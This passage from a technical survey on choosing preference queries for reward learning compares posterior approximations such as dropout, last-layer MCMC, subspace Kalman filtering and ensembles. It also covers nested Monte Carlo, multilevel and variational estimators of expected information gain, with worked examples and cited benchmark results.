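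*RewardUQ* did not select any queries, and it measured confidence by intervals around each response's reward, whereas EIG uses only reward differences. Adding a constant to one head's rewards changes none of its predicted preferences but widens the interval around every response, so the training loss includes a term that centres rewards around zero. EIG needs no such correction. The intervals also depended on hand-set multipliers, which were 2 standard deviations for heads and dropout but 0.5 for the linear head. For speed, the linear head left out the factor $p(1-p)$ in its curvature. That factor is at most 1/4, so omitting it makes the standard deviation too small by a factor of at least two wherever the answers outweigh the prior. Different interval widths could change the ranking of methods.

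### Dropout masks

Dropout switches off random units or weights both during and after training, and each random mask defines a slightly different network. Training takes about as much computation as it would for a single network, and the program can then draw any number of masks. In theory, the masks give samples from a distribution in a restricted family, which training fits to the posterior.

The restriction is severe. Suppose the mask applies only to the features entering the last layer, drops each with probability $q$, and scales up the rest to keep the average unchanged. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $\delta_j$ the difference in that feature between the two options, the reward difference has variance

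$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j (w_j \delta_j)^2$$

across masks. The number of answers does not appear in this formula. If ten times as many answers led to the same weights, the posterior variance would fall to roughly a tenth, but the dropout variance would stay the same. The designer's choice of $q$ therefore does much of the work that the data should do.

A program must also use the same mask for both options in a query, and for every step of both movements. Standard software usually draws a new mask for each input. Suppose separate masks make the two options' rewards vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reward difference between two identical options then has variance 2, and the estimator scores the pair at 0.22 bits. With a shared mask, the difference is always zero, so the score is also zero.

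A network can also output a spread directly, without masks or copies. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a language model to read $N$ example comparisons in its prompt and then give a Beta distribution over the probability that one response beats another. Hong and colleagues prove that, if the network could set its output freely for each pair, the best value of the Beta distribution's concentration under a uniform prior would be $2 + N/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty during training. With $\lambda = 1$, the concentration would be 3 after one example and 18 after 16, for every pair. Such a concentration would not show which pairs the training data cover poorly, so it is a doubtful input to EIG. Hong and colleagues designed the method to adapt to new preferences and do not propose it for choosing queries.

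### Running MCMC on the last layer only

Last-layer MCMC first trains the whole network by gradient descent, then freezes everything except the last layer and samples that layer's weights with a Markov chain. If the final hidden layer has 64 units, the chain explores about 65 dimensions. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior over that layer's weights has only one peak.

A long enough chain samples the correct posterior for the last layer, given the learned features. Unlike the last-layer Laplace approximation, it does not assume that this posterior is Gaussian, but it also treats the features as certain. If the network maps two options to the same features, the estimated information gain from comparing them is therefore zero, however uncertain their relative reward really is.

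Scoring takes little computation because every sample shares the same features. The program can add up the features along each movement once, and each further sample takes one dot product per query. Updating is slow because each new answer requires more training and another sampling chain. Zhou and Biyik ran a gradient-based sampler for 20 warm-up steps and 500 further steps after each answer.

### Filtering in a low-dimensional subspace

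Zhou and Biyik's own method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a Gaussian over a limited set of directions that can cut across all layers. It writes the network's parameters as

$$\theta = \theta_* + P z,$$

where $\theta_*$ is a trained starting network, $P$ is a fixed matrix and $z$ contains 200 coordinates. Each draw of $z$ gives a complete network. For the HalfCheetah model, the covariance of $z$ has 40,000 entries, while a covariance for all the parameters would have about 29 million.

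The construction starts with eight labelled queries:

1. Train the network on them for 420 steps of stochastic gradient descent.
2. Discard the first 20 parameter settings and keep every second one after that, which leaves 200.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these settings varied most. The directions become the columns of $P$.
4. Set $\theta_*$ to the final parameters, and start $z$ from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 0.07 in each direction.

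After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of $z$. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of "A" at the current mean, and let $y$ be 1 if the person chose "A" and 0 otherwise. Let $g$ be the gradient of the scaled reward difference with respect to $z$. In a simplified form with one observation per answer, the update is

$$h = p(1-p)\,g, \qquad S = h^\top \Sigma h + V, \qquad K = \frac{\Sigma h}{S},$$

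$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y - p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - S K K^\top.$$

Here $V$ is the assumed noise in an answer. The program also adds a small amount to $\Sigma$ each round so that the network can keep changing. The method is fast because it never returns to earlier answers.

Suppose a query has $p = 0.5$ and $g = 4$ along a single direction with variance $V = 0.07$. Then $h = 1$ and the gain $K$ is 0.5. An answer of "A" moves the mean from 0 to 0.25 and halves the variance to 0.035. The Laplace approximation to the same posterior has a mean of 0.11 and a variance of 0.055.

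The filter moves further because it uses a constant noise variance of 0.07, while a logistic answer has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when both options are equally likely. The filter therefore gives an answer in that case at least 3.6 times the weight that the logistic model implies. The excess shrinks as predictions become more one-sided. Zhou and Biyik chose the noise levels by search and report that performance is sensitive to all of them. The model overfit when the starting variance was too large and $V$ was too small, and it barely learned with the opposite setting.

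The samples also cannot represent uncertainty outside the 200 directions. Random directions can be used instead and need no labelled data. In a test on one task, they did worse than the trained directions in small subspaces but matched or outperformed them as the subspace grew.

### How disagreement differs from information gain

Many programs that use ensembles score queries by disagreement between the networks instead of EIG. One version depends only on which option each network prefers. If a share $r$ prefers $A$, the score is $r(1-r)$. Another version, which Gleave and Irving used, is the variance of the answer probabilities. Three queries, each with the predictions of five networks, show how far these scores can differ.

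| Query | Probabilities of "A" | $r(1-r)$ | Variance of probabilities | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Clear split | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.038 | 0.114 |
| One outlier | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.171 |

Counting how many networks prefer each option gives the close call and the clear split the same score, although the clear split has 16 times the EIG. The outlier query scores zero because all five networks prefer $A$, yet it has the highest EIG. An answer of "B" is unlikely, but it would raise the fifth network's weight from 20% to 91%.

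The variance of the probabilities distinguishes the close call from the clear split but still ranks the outlier query below the clear split. EIG is roughly this variance divided by twice the answer noise, so it weights disagreement more heavily when the answers have little noise.

That advantage depends on the fifth network being a plausible reward function. If it differs from the others only because its training went badly, the query mainly tests a training artifact. EIG is more sensitive to such artifacts than a simple count of preferences, especially with five networks, where random error in the scores is already large.

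In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Daniel Shin, Anca Dragan and Daniel Brown tested ensembles and dropout, each with both $r(1-r)$ and EIG. Each combination chose segments from recorded data, learned a reward from simulated answers and trained a policy on the same recordings. The table gives the policy's performance on the five tasks they selected for reward learning, scaled so that 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward and 0 matches random behaviour.

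| Task | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, EIG | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Robot kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Dropout did worse than random queries in nine of its ten comparisons, which is consistent with its weak uncertainty estimates. It is less clear whether disagreement or EIG is the better score. Disagreement had the best result on three tasks, and Shin and colleagues recommend it, saying that it beat random queries on all five. In their own results, however, it did not beat them on merging traffic. EIG has a slightly higher average over the five tasks, at 102 against 98, but only because of the kitchen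 task. There the true reward itself led to a score of just 0.3, so small differences become large percentages. Every figure is an average of only three runs.

A pilot study with six people also favoured ensemble disagreement, which led to a score of 122.6 in the medium maze, compared with 134.6 for the true reward.

### Five substitutes on twelve control tasks

In a larger comparison in 2026, Zhou and Biyik tested their subspace filter against an ensemble, dropout, last-layer MCMC and a Laplace approximation over the whole network. The 12 simulated tasks covered running and hopping robots, a robotic hand twirling a pen, and mazes. In each task, every run started with the same eight labelled queries and then asked 60 more, chosen either at random or by highest EIG. Simulated answers followed the logistic model and were wrong roughly 5 to 15% of the time. Each method ran with 12 random seeds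 per task. The ensemble had five networks, and the other methods used 100 samples each.

They measured how well each reward model predicted 3,000 held-out answers during learning, and summarised this as the normalised area under the log-likelihood curve. The table shows how much EIG selection improved this area over random selection, and how far the filter was ahead of each alternative when both used EIG selection.

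| Method | EIG minus random | $p$-value | Filter's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace filter | 0.01 | 0.077 | – |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Whole-network Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | < 0.001 | 0.01 |

The filter's lead was significant over every method except last-layer MCMC ($p = 0.064$). It still led when Zhou and Biyik gave every method five samples, so the larger sample count does not explain the result.

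Choosing queries by EIG clearly improved the ensemble, the Laplace approximation and last-layer MCMC, but the tests did not show that it beat random selection for the filter or dropout. Zhou and Biyik conclude the same about the filter, their own method, although they write in the appendix that active selection outperformed random selection for all five. The filter's advantage therefore comes mostly from learning well from whatever answers it receives. The ensemble gained most from choosing its queries by EIG, despite having only five noisy samples per score, but it also had more room to improve.

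EIG still did better than the other scores they tried, and was the only one that matched or beat random selection for all five methods. Neither the filter nor last-layer MCMC improved on random selection when the program chose queries by disagreement or by the entropy of the average prediction. With disagreement, the filter did especially badly on one pen-twirling task and one maze. This is better evidence for EIG over disagreement than the three-run comparison by Shin and colleagues, though it concerns the quality of predictions rather than policies.

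Running times differed far more than accuracy. With active selection, the filter took 12 minutes, the ensemble roughly five times as long, whole-network Laplace 355 minutes and last-layer MCMC 780 minutes. The filter is faster mostly because it processes only the latest answer, while the other methods retrain on all the answers. When Zhou and Biyik reduced the other methods' training to match the filter's computation, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn, but last-layer MCMC still worked.

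They checked calibration in detail on one walking task with three seeds. The filter had the lowest calibration error and the second-best Brier score (the mean squared error of its probabilities), after the actively trained ensemble. Across all tasks, the filter and last-layer MCMC were the best calibrated. As with Gleave and Irving's ensemble, these measures assess the average prediction and don't show whether the samples disagree on the right queries.

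Better predictions did not lead to better policies. The policies performed about equally well whichever of the five methods supplied the reward, and close to policies trained on the true reward. The choice of tasks may partly explain this. Shin and colleagues had found that on many datasets from the same benchmark, a constant reward works almost as well as the true one because the recorded behaviour is already good. On one of the HalfCheetah datasets, for example, training on the true reward gave a score of 4,096, and training on a constant reward gave 3,984.

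Two further tests used more realistic inputs. The first had three tasks with recordings from physical robot arms, and counted successful attempts as preferred to failed ones. The filter and last-layer MCMC predicted best there. The second had three image-based tasks, for which the program first trained an image network on 150 labelled queries, then filtered only the parameters of a small head on top of it. In these tasks the filter matched the ensemble, and active selection helped overall but not consistently.

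The simulated answers for each task all came from one consistent reward function. When Zhou and Biyik replaced them with preferences collected from many people, no method predicted the answers well, and active selection did not beat random selection with any method. They suggest that the annotators wanted different things, which would give the posterior several peaks that a single Gaussian cannot represent. The ensemble could in principle have covered several peaks, but it did no better. If the annotators did want different things, the choice model is wrong because it assumes one reward function behind all the answers, and a better approximation to its posterior would not correct that.

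## Nested Monte Carlo for answers that cannot be listed

The sample estimator adds up one term for every possible answer, which is impractical for long rankings, continuous ratings and written comments. Large batches cause the same problem, since 20 two-way comparisons asked together have 1,048,576 joint answers. For such queries, a program can simulate answers instead of listing them, but it must then estimate a separate average for each simulated answer.

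With $M$ posterior samples, listing all $K$ possible answers requires computing $MK$ answer probabilities, while simulating $N$ answers requires about $NM$. Since $N$ usually has to be in the thousands, listing is easier for a ten-point scale or a ranking of six options (720 answers). A slider can also be listed by treating it as 101 separate positions. Simulation becomes worthwhile for rankings of eight or more options, batches of more than about a dozen comparisons, and text.

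Simulation also requires a model that can both generate an answer and compute its probability under any reward parameters. This is easy for a ranking. The program picks a favourite with the logistic choice model, removes it and repeats, and the ranking's probability is the product of the probabilities of those picks. For free text, a designer needs a language model whose output probabilities depend on $\theta$. Huan and colleagues call a model implicit when its probabilities may be unavailable, and the method below does not work for such models.

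### The estimator

The expected information gain is the average of $\ln P(y \mid Q, \theta) - \ln P(y \mid Q, D)$ over parameters from the posterior and the answers they generate. Nested Monte Carlo estimates it as follows:

1. Draw $\theta_{n,0}$ from the current posterior and simulate an answer $y_n$ from $P(y \mid Q, \theta_{n,0})$.
2. Compute $\ln P(y_n \mid Q, \theta_{n,0})$.
3. Draw $M$ fresh samples $\theta_{n,1}, \dots, \theta_{n,M}$, average the probabilities they give to $y_n$, and take the logarithm of that average.
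4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for $N$ simulated answers and average the differences.

In symbols,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}_{N,M} = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\ln P(y_n \mid Q, \theta_{n,0}) - \ln\left(\frac1M \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(y_n \mid Q, \theta_{n,m})\right)\right].$$

For a continuous answer, probability densities replace the probabilities. The inner samples must be fresh, because including $\theta_{n,0}$ in the inner average turns the estimate into a lower bound.

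### Why the estimate is too high on average

Fix an answer $y$. Let $p(y)$ be its true average probability and $\hat p(y)$ the inner estimate, and let $\delta = \hat p(y)/p(y) - 1$ be the relative error. For small errors,

$$\ln \hat p(y) = \ln p(y) + \ln(1+\delta) \approx \ln p(y) + \delta - \tfrac12\delta^2.$$

The average of $\delta$ is zero, and the average of $\delta^2$ is the variance of a single term, $P(y \mid \theta)/p(y)$, divided by $M$. The estimated logarithm is therefore too low on average. The estimator subtracts it, so the score is too high:

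$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{1}{2M}\,\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_\theta\!\left(\frac{P(y \mid \theta)}{p(y)}\right)\right].$$

Beck, Dia and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Bayesian experimental design*, give the same expression. (A similar formula in Feng and Marzouk (2019), *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design*, lacks the factor ½.)

For a two-way comparison, let $p$ be the average probability of "A" and $v$ the variance of that probability across the posterior. Averaging over the two answers gives

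$$\frac{1}{2M}\left[p \cdot \frac{v}{p^2} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{v}{(1-p)^2}\right] = \frac{v}{2Mp(1-p)} \approx +\frac{\mathrm{EIG}}{M}.$$

This bias is the same size as the sample estimator's but has the opposite sign. With 20 inner samples, a query worth 0.10 bits is estimated at about 0.105 bits on average.

The bias can be far larger when there are more possible answers. The expected variance in the formula can reach $K-1$ for $K$ answers, so the leading bias can reach $(K-1)/(2M)$. For a batch of ten comparisons, which has 1,024 joint answers, that is up to $511.5/M$ nats.

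### A rating with a known answer

Suppose a person rates one option on a continuous scale. The posterior for the option's reward is Gaussian with variance 1, and the rating equals the reward plus Gaussian noise with variance 0.1. The rating then has variance 1.1, so the exact EIG is $\tfrac12 \ln(1.1/0.1) = \tfrac12\ln 11 = 1.199$ nats. This known value makes the example a good test of a nested Monte Carlo program.

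The expected variance in the bias formula is $1/0.1 = 10$, so the leading bias is $1/(2M \times 0.1) = 5/M$ nats. With $M = 100$ it is 0.05 nats, or about 4% of the true value.

More precise ratings make the inner average harder to estimate.

| Noise variance | Exact EIG (nats) | Leading bias (nats) | $M$ for a leading bias of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | $0.5/M$ | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.199 | $5/M$ | 100 |
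| 0.01 | 2.308 | $50/M$ | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.454 | $500/M$ | 10,000 |

An inner sample contributes to the average only if its reward lies close to the simulated rating. With a noise variance of 0.1, about 47% of the samples fall within two noise standard deviations of a rating of 0. With a noise variance of 0.001, only 5% do, and the share falls to 0.7% for a rating of 2. The average then depends on the few samples near the rating, and it is much too low when there are none. In this Gaussian example the leading bias is $(e^{2\,\mathrm{EIG}} - 1)/(2M)$, so each additional nat of information requires roughly seven times as many inner samples for the same bias.

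The expansion assumes small relative errors, which is a poor assumption for unusual ratings. More than half of the constant 5 comes from ratings more than three standard deviations from the mean, which are only 0.3% of all ratings. For these, 100 inner samples are too few for the expansion to hold. At $M = 100$ the formula overestimates the bias, giving 0.05 nats when numerical integration gives about 0.035. With a single inner sample, the average score is exactly 10 nats and the bias is 8.8, so the formula's value of 5 is too low. The formula can therefore help choose the order of magnitude of $M$, but it is too inaccurate to subtract from the score as a correction.

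Beck and colleagues point out that precise answers can also cause underflow. If every inner sample gives the simulated answer a density too small for the computer to represent, the average becomes zero and its logarithm is undefined. With a noise variance of 0.001, this happens in 64-bit arithmetic once all the samples are more than about 1.2 units from the simulated rating. Storing logarithms and subtracting the largest before exponentiating prevents the error, but the estimate can still be far too low.

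### Dividing the effort between the two averages

The estimator's variance falls in proportion to $1/N$ and its bias in proportion to $1/M$. The mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias, therefore has the form

$$\text{mean squared error} \approx \frac{a}{N} + \frac{b^2}{M^2}.$$

Raising $N$ alone removes only the first term. Rainforth and colleagues confirmed this on a problem with a known solution, where the estimator with a fixed $M$ converged to a wrong value as they increased $N$.

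For a total of $T = NM$ samples, the mean squared error is smallest when the squared bias is half the variance. This requires $N$ to grow in proportion to $M^2$, and the error then falls as $T^{-2/3}$, which is slower than the $T^{-1}$ rate of ordinary Monte Carlo.

In the rating example, $a = 0.91$ and $b = 5$, so the best split is $N \approx M^2/55$. With a million samples, that means 2,630 simulated ratings with about 380 inner samples each, and a typical error of 0.023 nats. Reducing that error tenfold takes a thousand times as many samples, or a billion, whereas ordinary Monte Carlo would need a hundred times as many. To reach an error of 0.01 nats, the nested method needs about 12 million samples, while a program that could compute $p(y)$ exactly would need about 9,000.

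Rainforth and colleagues prove the faster rate for functions whose slope and curvature stay within fixed limits. If only the slope is limited, their guarantee weakens to $1/N + 1/M$, and the best split gives $T^{-1/2}$. The logarithm satisfies neither condition near zero, so applying their theorem directly requires the inner average to stay above a fixed positive value. They also prove a weaker form of convergence, without a rate, that requires only that the expected error of each term vanish as $M$ grows.

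The best split at realistic budgets can differ from the theoretical one. In their test problem, the theoretical split was $N = T^{2/3}$, but the best exponent was around 0.5 for a thousand samples and 0.6 for ten million. Feng and Marzouk add that the constants $a$ and $b$ are hard to estimate, and that wrong values can make the theoretical split worse than a fixed ratio of $M$ to $N$. Beck and colleagues estimated the constants for one of their examples from a pilot run with $N = M = 100$. A program can check the result by doubling $M$ and seeing whether the score falls noticeably.

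### Drawing inner samples where they matter

Most inner samples are wasted because they come from the whole posterior, although only a small region of it could plausibly have produced the simulated answer. Importance sampling draws from that region and corrects for the change with weights. If $\pi(\theta)$ is the current posterior density and $q_n(\theta)$ the density of the new sampling distribution, the inner average becomes

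$$\hat p(y_n) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{P(y_n \mid Q, \theta_{n,m})\,\pi(\theta_{n,m})}{q_n(\theta_{n,m})}, \qquad \theta_{n,m}\sim q_n.$$

The ideal $q_n$ is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives after observing $y_n$, because every term would then equal $p(y_n)$ exactly and one sample would be enough. That distribution is usually unavailable, so Beck and colleagues fit a Laplace approximation to it for each simulated answer. They draw a few inner samples from the resulting Gaussian $q_n$ and average their weighted probabilities.

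In the rating example the Gaussian is exact, so the inner average has no error. For a rating of 1, the Gaussian has mean 0.91 and standard deviation 0.30. In other problems, a poor Gaussian makes the weights uneven and the estimate noisier, but the error still vanishes as $M$ grows, as long as $q_n$ covers the region that matters. Replacing the inner average with the Laplace formula leaves an error that more samples don't remove.

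Beck and colleagues tested the method on a nonlinear model with one unknown parameter and a measurement noise variance of 0.001. For an accuracy of 0.001 nats, it needed five inner samples instead of 100,000. It also needed about 30 model evaluations to find the peak for each simulated answer, so total work fell by a smaller factor. At an accuracy of 0.01 nats, it ran about 100 times faster than plain nested Monte Carlo.

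That saving applies to a single query. Scoring 10,000 candidate queries with 2,000 simulated answers each would require 20 million peak searches per round. It is more practical to rank the pool with a rough score and use importance sampling only for the leading candidates.

### Replacing one expensive average with a series of corrections

Importance sampling reduces the number of inner samples needed, but nested Monte Carlo still takes work proportional to $\varepsilon^{-3}$ to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (Goda, Hironaka and Iwamoto, 2019) reduces this to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, the rate of ordinary Monte Carlo.

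Their method starts with a rough estimate and adds corrections. Let $E_\ell$ be the average score with $M_0 2^\ell$ inner samples, so each level uses twice as many as the one before. Then

$$E_L = E_0 + (E_1 - E_0) + (E_2 - E_1) + \dots + (E_L - E_{L-1}).$$

All the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the score at the most accurate level. The program estimates each difference separately:

1. At level 0, simulate many answers and score each with only $M_0$ inner samples.
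2. At each higher level, simulate new answers and draw $M_0 2^\ell$ inner samples for each.
3. Split those samples into two halves, with average probabilities $a$ and $b$. The average over the full set is $(a+b)/2$.
4. Compute the correction $\tfrac12(\ln a + \ln b) - \ln\frac{a+b}{2}$.
5. Average the corrections within each level and add these averages to the result from level 0.

For example, if the two halves give 0.2 and 0.4, the correction is $-0.059$ nats. The logarithm is concave, so a correction is never positive, and each level removes part of the upward bias. Moving from 64 to 128 inner samples in the rating example lowers the average score by $5/64 - 5/128 = 0.039$ nats, according to the leading formula.

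The method saves work by using the same samples on both sides of each difference. When $a$ and $b$ are close, the correction is approximately $-(a-b)^2/(8p(y)^2)$, which shrinks quickly as each half includes more samples. At best, its variance falls by a factor of four per level while the work per answer doubles. The optimal number of simulated answers then falls by a factor of about 2.8 per level, so the program simulates most of its answers at the lowest levels, where each one takes little work.

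Goda and colleagues prove the $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rate under a condition that limits how extreme the ratio $P(y \mid \theta)/p(y)$ can be when $\theta$ and $y$ are drawn independently. The ratio must have a finite average when raised to some power above 2, and so must its logarithm when raised to a sufficiently high power. The rating example barely meets this condition, because the ratio's average is infinite for every power above 2.05. Importance sampling makes the weighted ratio less extreme, so the two methods work well together.

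Goda and colleagues used Laplace-based importance sampling in both their multilevel and their nested estimators, so the reductions in computation they report are in addition to those from importance sampling. At an accuracy of 0.0005 nats, the nested estimator took over 380 times as much computation as the multilevel estimator on a linear model with two parameters. The ratio was over 50 with ten repeated measurements, and about 30 on a model of drug concentration in the blood with three parameters and 15 measurements.

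Choosing a query rarely requires such accuracy. In theory, the saving is inversely proportional to the tolerated error. If that held at an accuracy of 0.01 nats, the savings would be about 19, 2.5 and 1.5 times. For preference queries, better inner samples are therefore likely to help more than extra levels, unless the program needs a very precise score.

### Ignoring what the answer reveals about nuisance quantities

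Nuisance quantities, such as the person's consistency $\beta$ or a rater's habit of giving high ratings, can inflate these scores too. Suppose $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 4, and the reward of "A" is one unit higher than that of "B" under every plausible setting of the reward weights. The person chooses "A" with probability 0.62 or 0.98, depending on $\beta$. The answer gives 0.17 bits of information about $\beta$ but none about the reward weights.

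To measure only the information about the weights $w$, the program must average over the nuisance quantities $\eta$ before taking either logarithm:

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{M_2}\sum_{k=1}^{M_2}P(y_n \mid w_n, \eta_{n,k})\right) - \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{M_1}\sum_{j=1}^{M_1}P(y_n \mid w_{n,j}, \eta_{n,j})\right)\right].$$

Here $y_n$ comes from $w_n$ and a separate draw of $\eta$, each $\eta_{n,k}$ comes from the distribution of $\eta$ given $w_n$, and the pairs in the second average come from the joint posterior. Both logarithms are now too low on average, and their errors have opposite effects on the score. The bias is $C_1/M_1 - C_2/M_2$ for two positive constants, so it can now have either sign, as Feng and Marzouk note.

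Bartuska, Espath and Tempone (2023), in *Small-Noise Approximation for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design with Nuisance Uncertainty*, calculate that the additional average quadruples the computational work when the two inner averages are equally variable. The work still doubles when one has only 17% of the other's variance.

It also matters for queries with listable answers. In the $\beta$ example, a program that lists both answers can still overestimate the information about the weights, because it has to compute the entropy of an average over $\beta$. With ten random draws of $\beta$ for each setting of the weights, a query worth zero would score about 0.015 bits. Since $\beta$ is a single number, the program can avoid this error with a weighted sum over a grid of values. For each $w$, it weights each grid value by its prior probability times the probability of all the earlier answers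 under $w$ and that $\beta$. With 20 grid values and 15 earlier answers, the program computes 300 probabilities per posterior sample, once per round.

A grid becomes impractical with many nuisance quantities. If the uncertainty in these quantities is small compared with the answer noise, Bartuska and colleagues approximate the effect of these quantities as linear and include it in the noise covariance, which removes the additional average. For example, if a rater's unknown offset has variance 0.02 and the rating noise has variance 0.1, the combined noise has variance 0.12, and the rating's information gain falls from 1.199 to 1.117 nats.

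Feng and Marzouk's layered multiple importance sampling handles larger nuisance effects. It exploits the fact that inner samples for one simulated answer can help locate the right region for the next:

1. Draw all the outer samples, simulate their answers and store the model's predictions.
2. For the next answer, reweight the samples drawn so far by how well they explain it, correcting for the distributions they came from.
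3. Use the weighted samples to estimate the mean and covariance of the parameters given that answer.
4. Form a heavy-tailed t-distribution with that mean and covariance, and a matching one for the nuisance quantities given $w_n$.
5. Draw new inner samples from these distributions, compute both averages with importance weights, and keep the samples from the joint distribution for later answers.

The heavy tails protect against a covariance estimate that is too small. The method needs no derivatives or peak search. On linear and nonlinear test problems, it reduced the mean squared error by several orders of magnitude for the same number of model evaluations.

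That comparison counts model evaluations, which suits problems where each evaluation requires solving differential equations. Reweighting the stored samples also takes computation, which grows with the square of the number of samples unless the program discards unhelpful ones. With a linear reward, each evaluation is a single dot product, so reweighting could take longer than the sampling it saves. The method is more promising for a large neural reward model, whose stored reward predictions can be reused for every simulated answer.

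### When the posterior exists only as MCMC samples

The methods above assume that a program can draw any number of fresh samples and evaluate their density. After a few preference answers, it usually has only a set of samples from a Markov chain.

Plain nested Monte Carlo needs no density, so it still works. The program can simulate answers with one group of posterior samples and reuse a second group for every inner average, with the two groups preferably drawn from independent chains. This reuse has little effect on accuracy. For a fixed inner group, $\hat p$ is a probability distribution over answers, and the average score exceeds the EIG by exactly the Kullback-Leibler divergence from $p$ to $\hat p$. That divergence shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, as the bias did with fresh samples. With 2,630 outer and 380 inner samples, the program evaluates 3,010 reward functions per option instead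 of a million. It still computes a million answer probabilities, but each takes little computation once the rewards are known.

As with the sample estimator, the effective sample size should replace $M$ in the bias formula. Rainforth and colleagues cite Fort and colleagues' analysis of outer samples from a Markov chain. An ensemble of five networks raises a more serious problem, because getting more inner samples requires training more networks. In the rating example, the leading bias term with five samples is 1 nat, almost as large as the information gain.

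Importance sampling requires the density $\pi(\theta)$, which samples alone do not supply. The program can compute the unnormalised posterior $g(\theta)$ but not the constant $Z$ in $\pi = g/Z$. Using $g$ in place of $\pi$ lowers every score by $\ln Z$, which doesn't change the ranking because $Z$ is the same for all queries in a round. A stopping rule that weighs information against the effort of asking does need $Z$. The program can estimate it once per round by fitting a Gaussian or t-distribution $q$ to the chain's samples, drawing from $q$ and averaging $g/q$. With 15 earlier answers, evaluating $g$ means computing 15 answer probabilities per inner sample, so the work grows as the person answers more queries.

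Nested Monte Carlo is still used for sequential problems of this kind. *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models* (Zhu and Hainy, 2026) uses it to choose the next physical experiment from a finite list, averaging over the posterior of a model that combines simulator runs with measurements. The adaptive version updates that posterior after every experiment. Zhu and Hainy keep the calculation feasible by replacing large mixtures of Gaussians with smaller ones and by updating covariance matrices instead of recomputing them.

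## Bounding the information gain from below and above

Nested Monte Carlo estimates a new average for every simulated answer and then discards it. A program can instead fit one function that covers all the answers. This gives a variational bound, which is provably below or above the EIG and moves closer to it as the fit improves. If one query's lower bound exceeds another's upper bound, the first query has the higher EIG, even if both bounds are rough.

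### Two unknown distributions, two bounds

Let $\pi(\theta)$ be the current reward posterior, $p(\theta \mid y)$ the posterior after an answer $y$, and $p(y)$ the predicted distribution of answers. The two forms of the EIG are then

$$\mathrm{EIG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(\theta \mid y)}{\pi(\theta)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y \mid Q,\theta)}{p(y)}\right],$$

where the averages run over parameters from $\pi$ and the answers they generate. In the first form, replace the unknown $p(\theta \mid y)$ with any distribution $q(\theta \mid y)$ that takes the answer as an input. Subtracting the result from the EIG cancels $\pi(\theta)$ and leaves

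$$\mathrm{EIG} - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{q(\theta \mid y)}{\pi(\theta)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid y)\,\|\,q(\theta \mid y)\big)\big] \ge 0.$$

A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, so the expression with $q$ is a lower bound. It is named after David Barber and Felix Agakov, who used it in 2003 to study noisy communication channels. In the second form, replacing $p(y)$ with an approximate distribution of answers $q(y)$ gives an upper bound:

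$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y \mid Q,\theta)}{q(y)}\right] - \mathrm{EIG} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y)\,\|\,q(y)\big) \ge 0.$$

The program simulates pairs of parameters and answers and uses them to adjust $q$ by gradient steps, raising the lower bound or reducing the upper one. If $q$ fits poorly, the bound is loose but still valid.

In the earlier rating example, the reward has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.1, so the exact EIG is 1.199 nats. A crude $q(\theta \mid y)$ that ignores the prior, with mean $y$ and variance 0.1, gives a lower bound of 1.151 nats. A crude Gaussian $q(y)$ with variance 2 instead of the correct 1.1 gives an upper bound of 1.273 nats. Fitting the mean and variance in each case would bring both bounds to 1.199 nats.

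The lower bound needs the density $\pi(\theta)$, which a program with only MCMC samples doesn't have. But the average of $-\ln \pi(\theta)$ is the same for every query, so the program can compare queries without it, as Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. The program does need this average to compare a lower bound of this kind with an upper bound.

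### The sample estimator is a contrastive lower bound

Posterior samples can also supply the approximation to $p(y)$, with nothing to fit. Draw $\theta_1$, simulate an answer $y$ from it, and draw $M-1$ more samples for contrast. Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*, call the following bound prior contrastive estimation:

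$$\mathrm{EIG} \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y \mid Q,\theta_1)}{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}P(y \mid Q,\theta_m)}\right].$$

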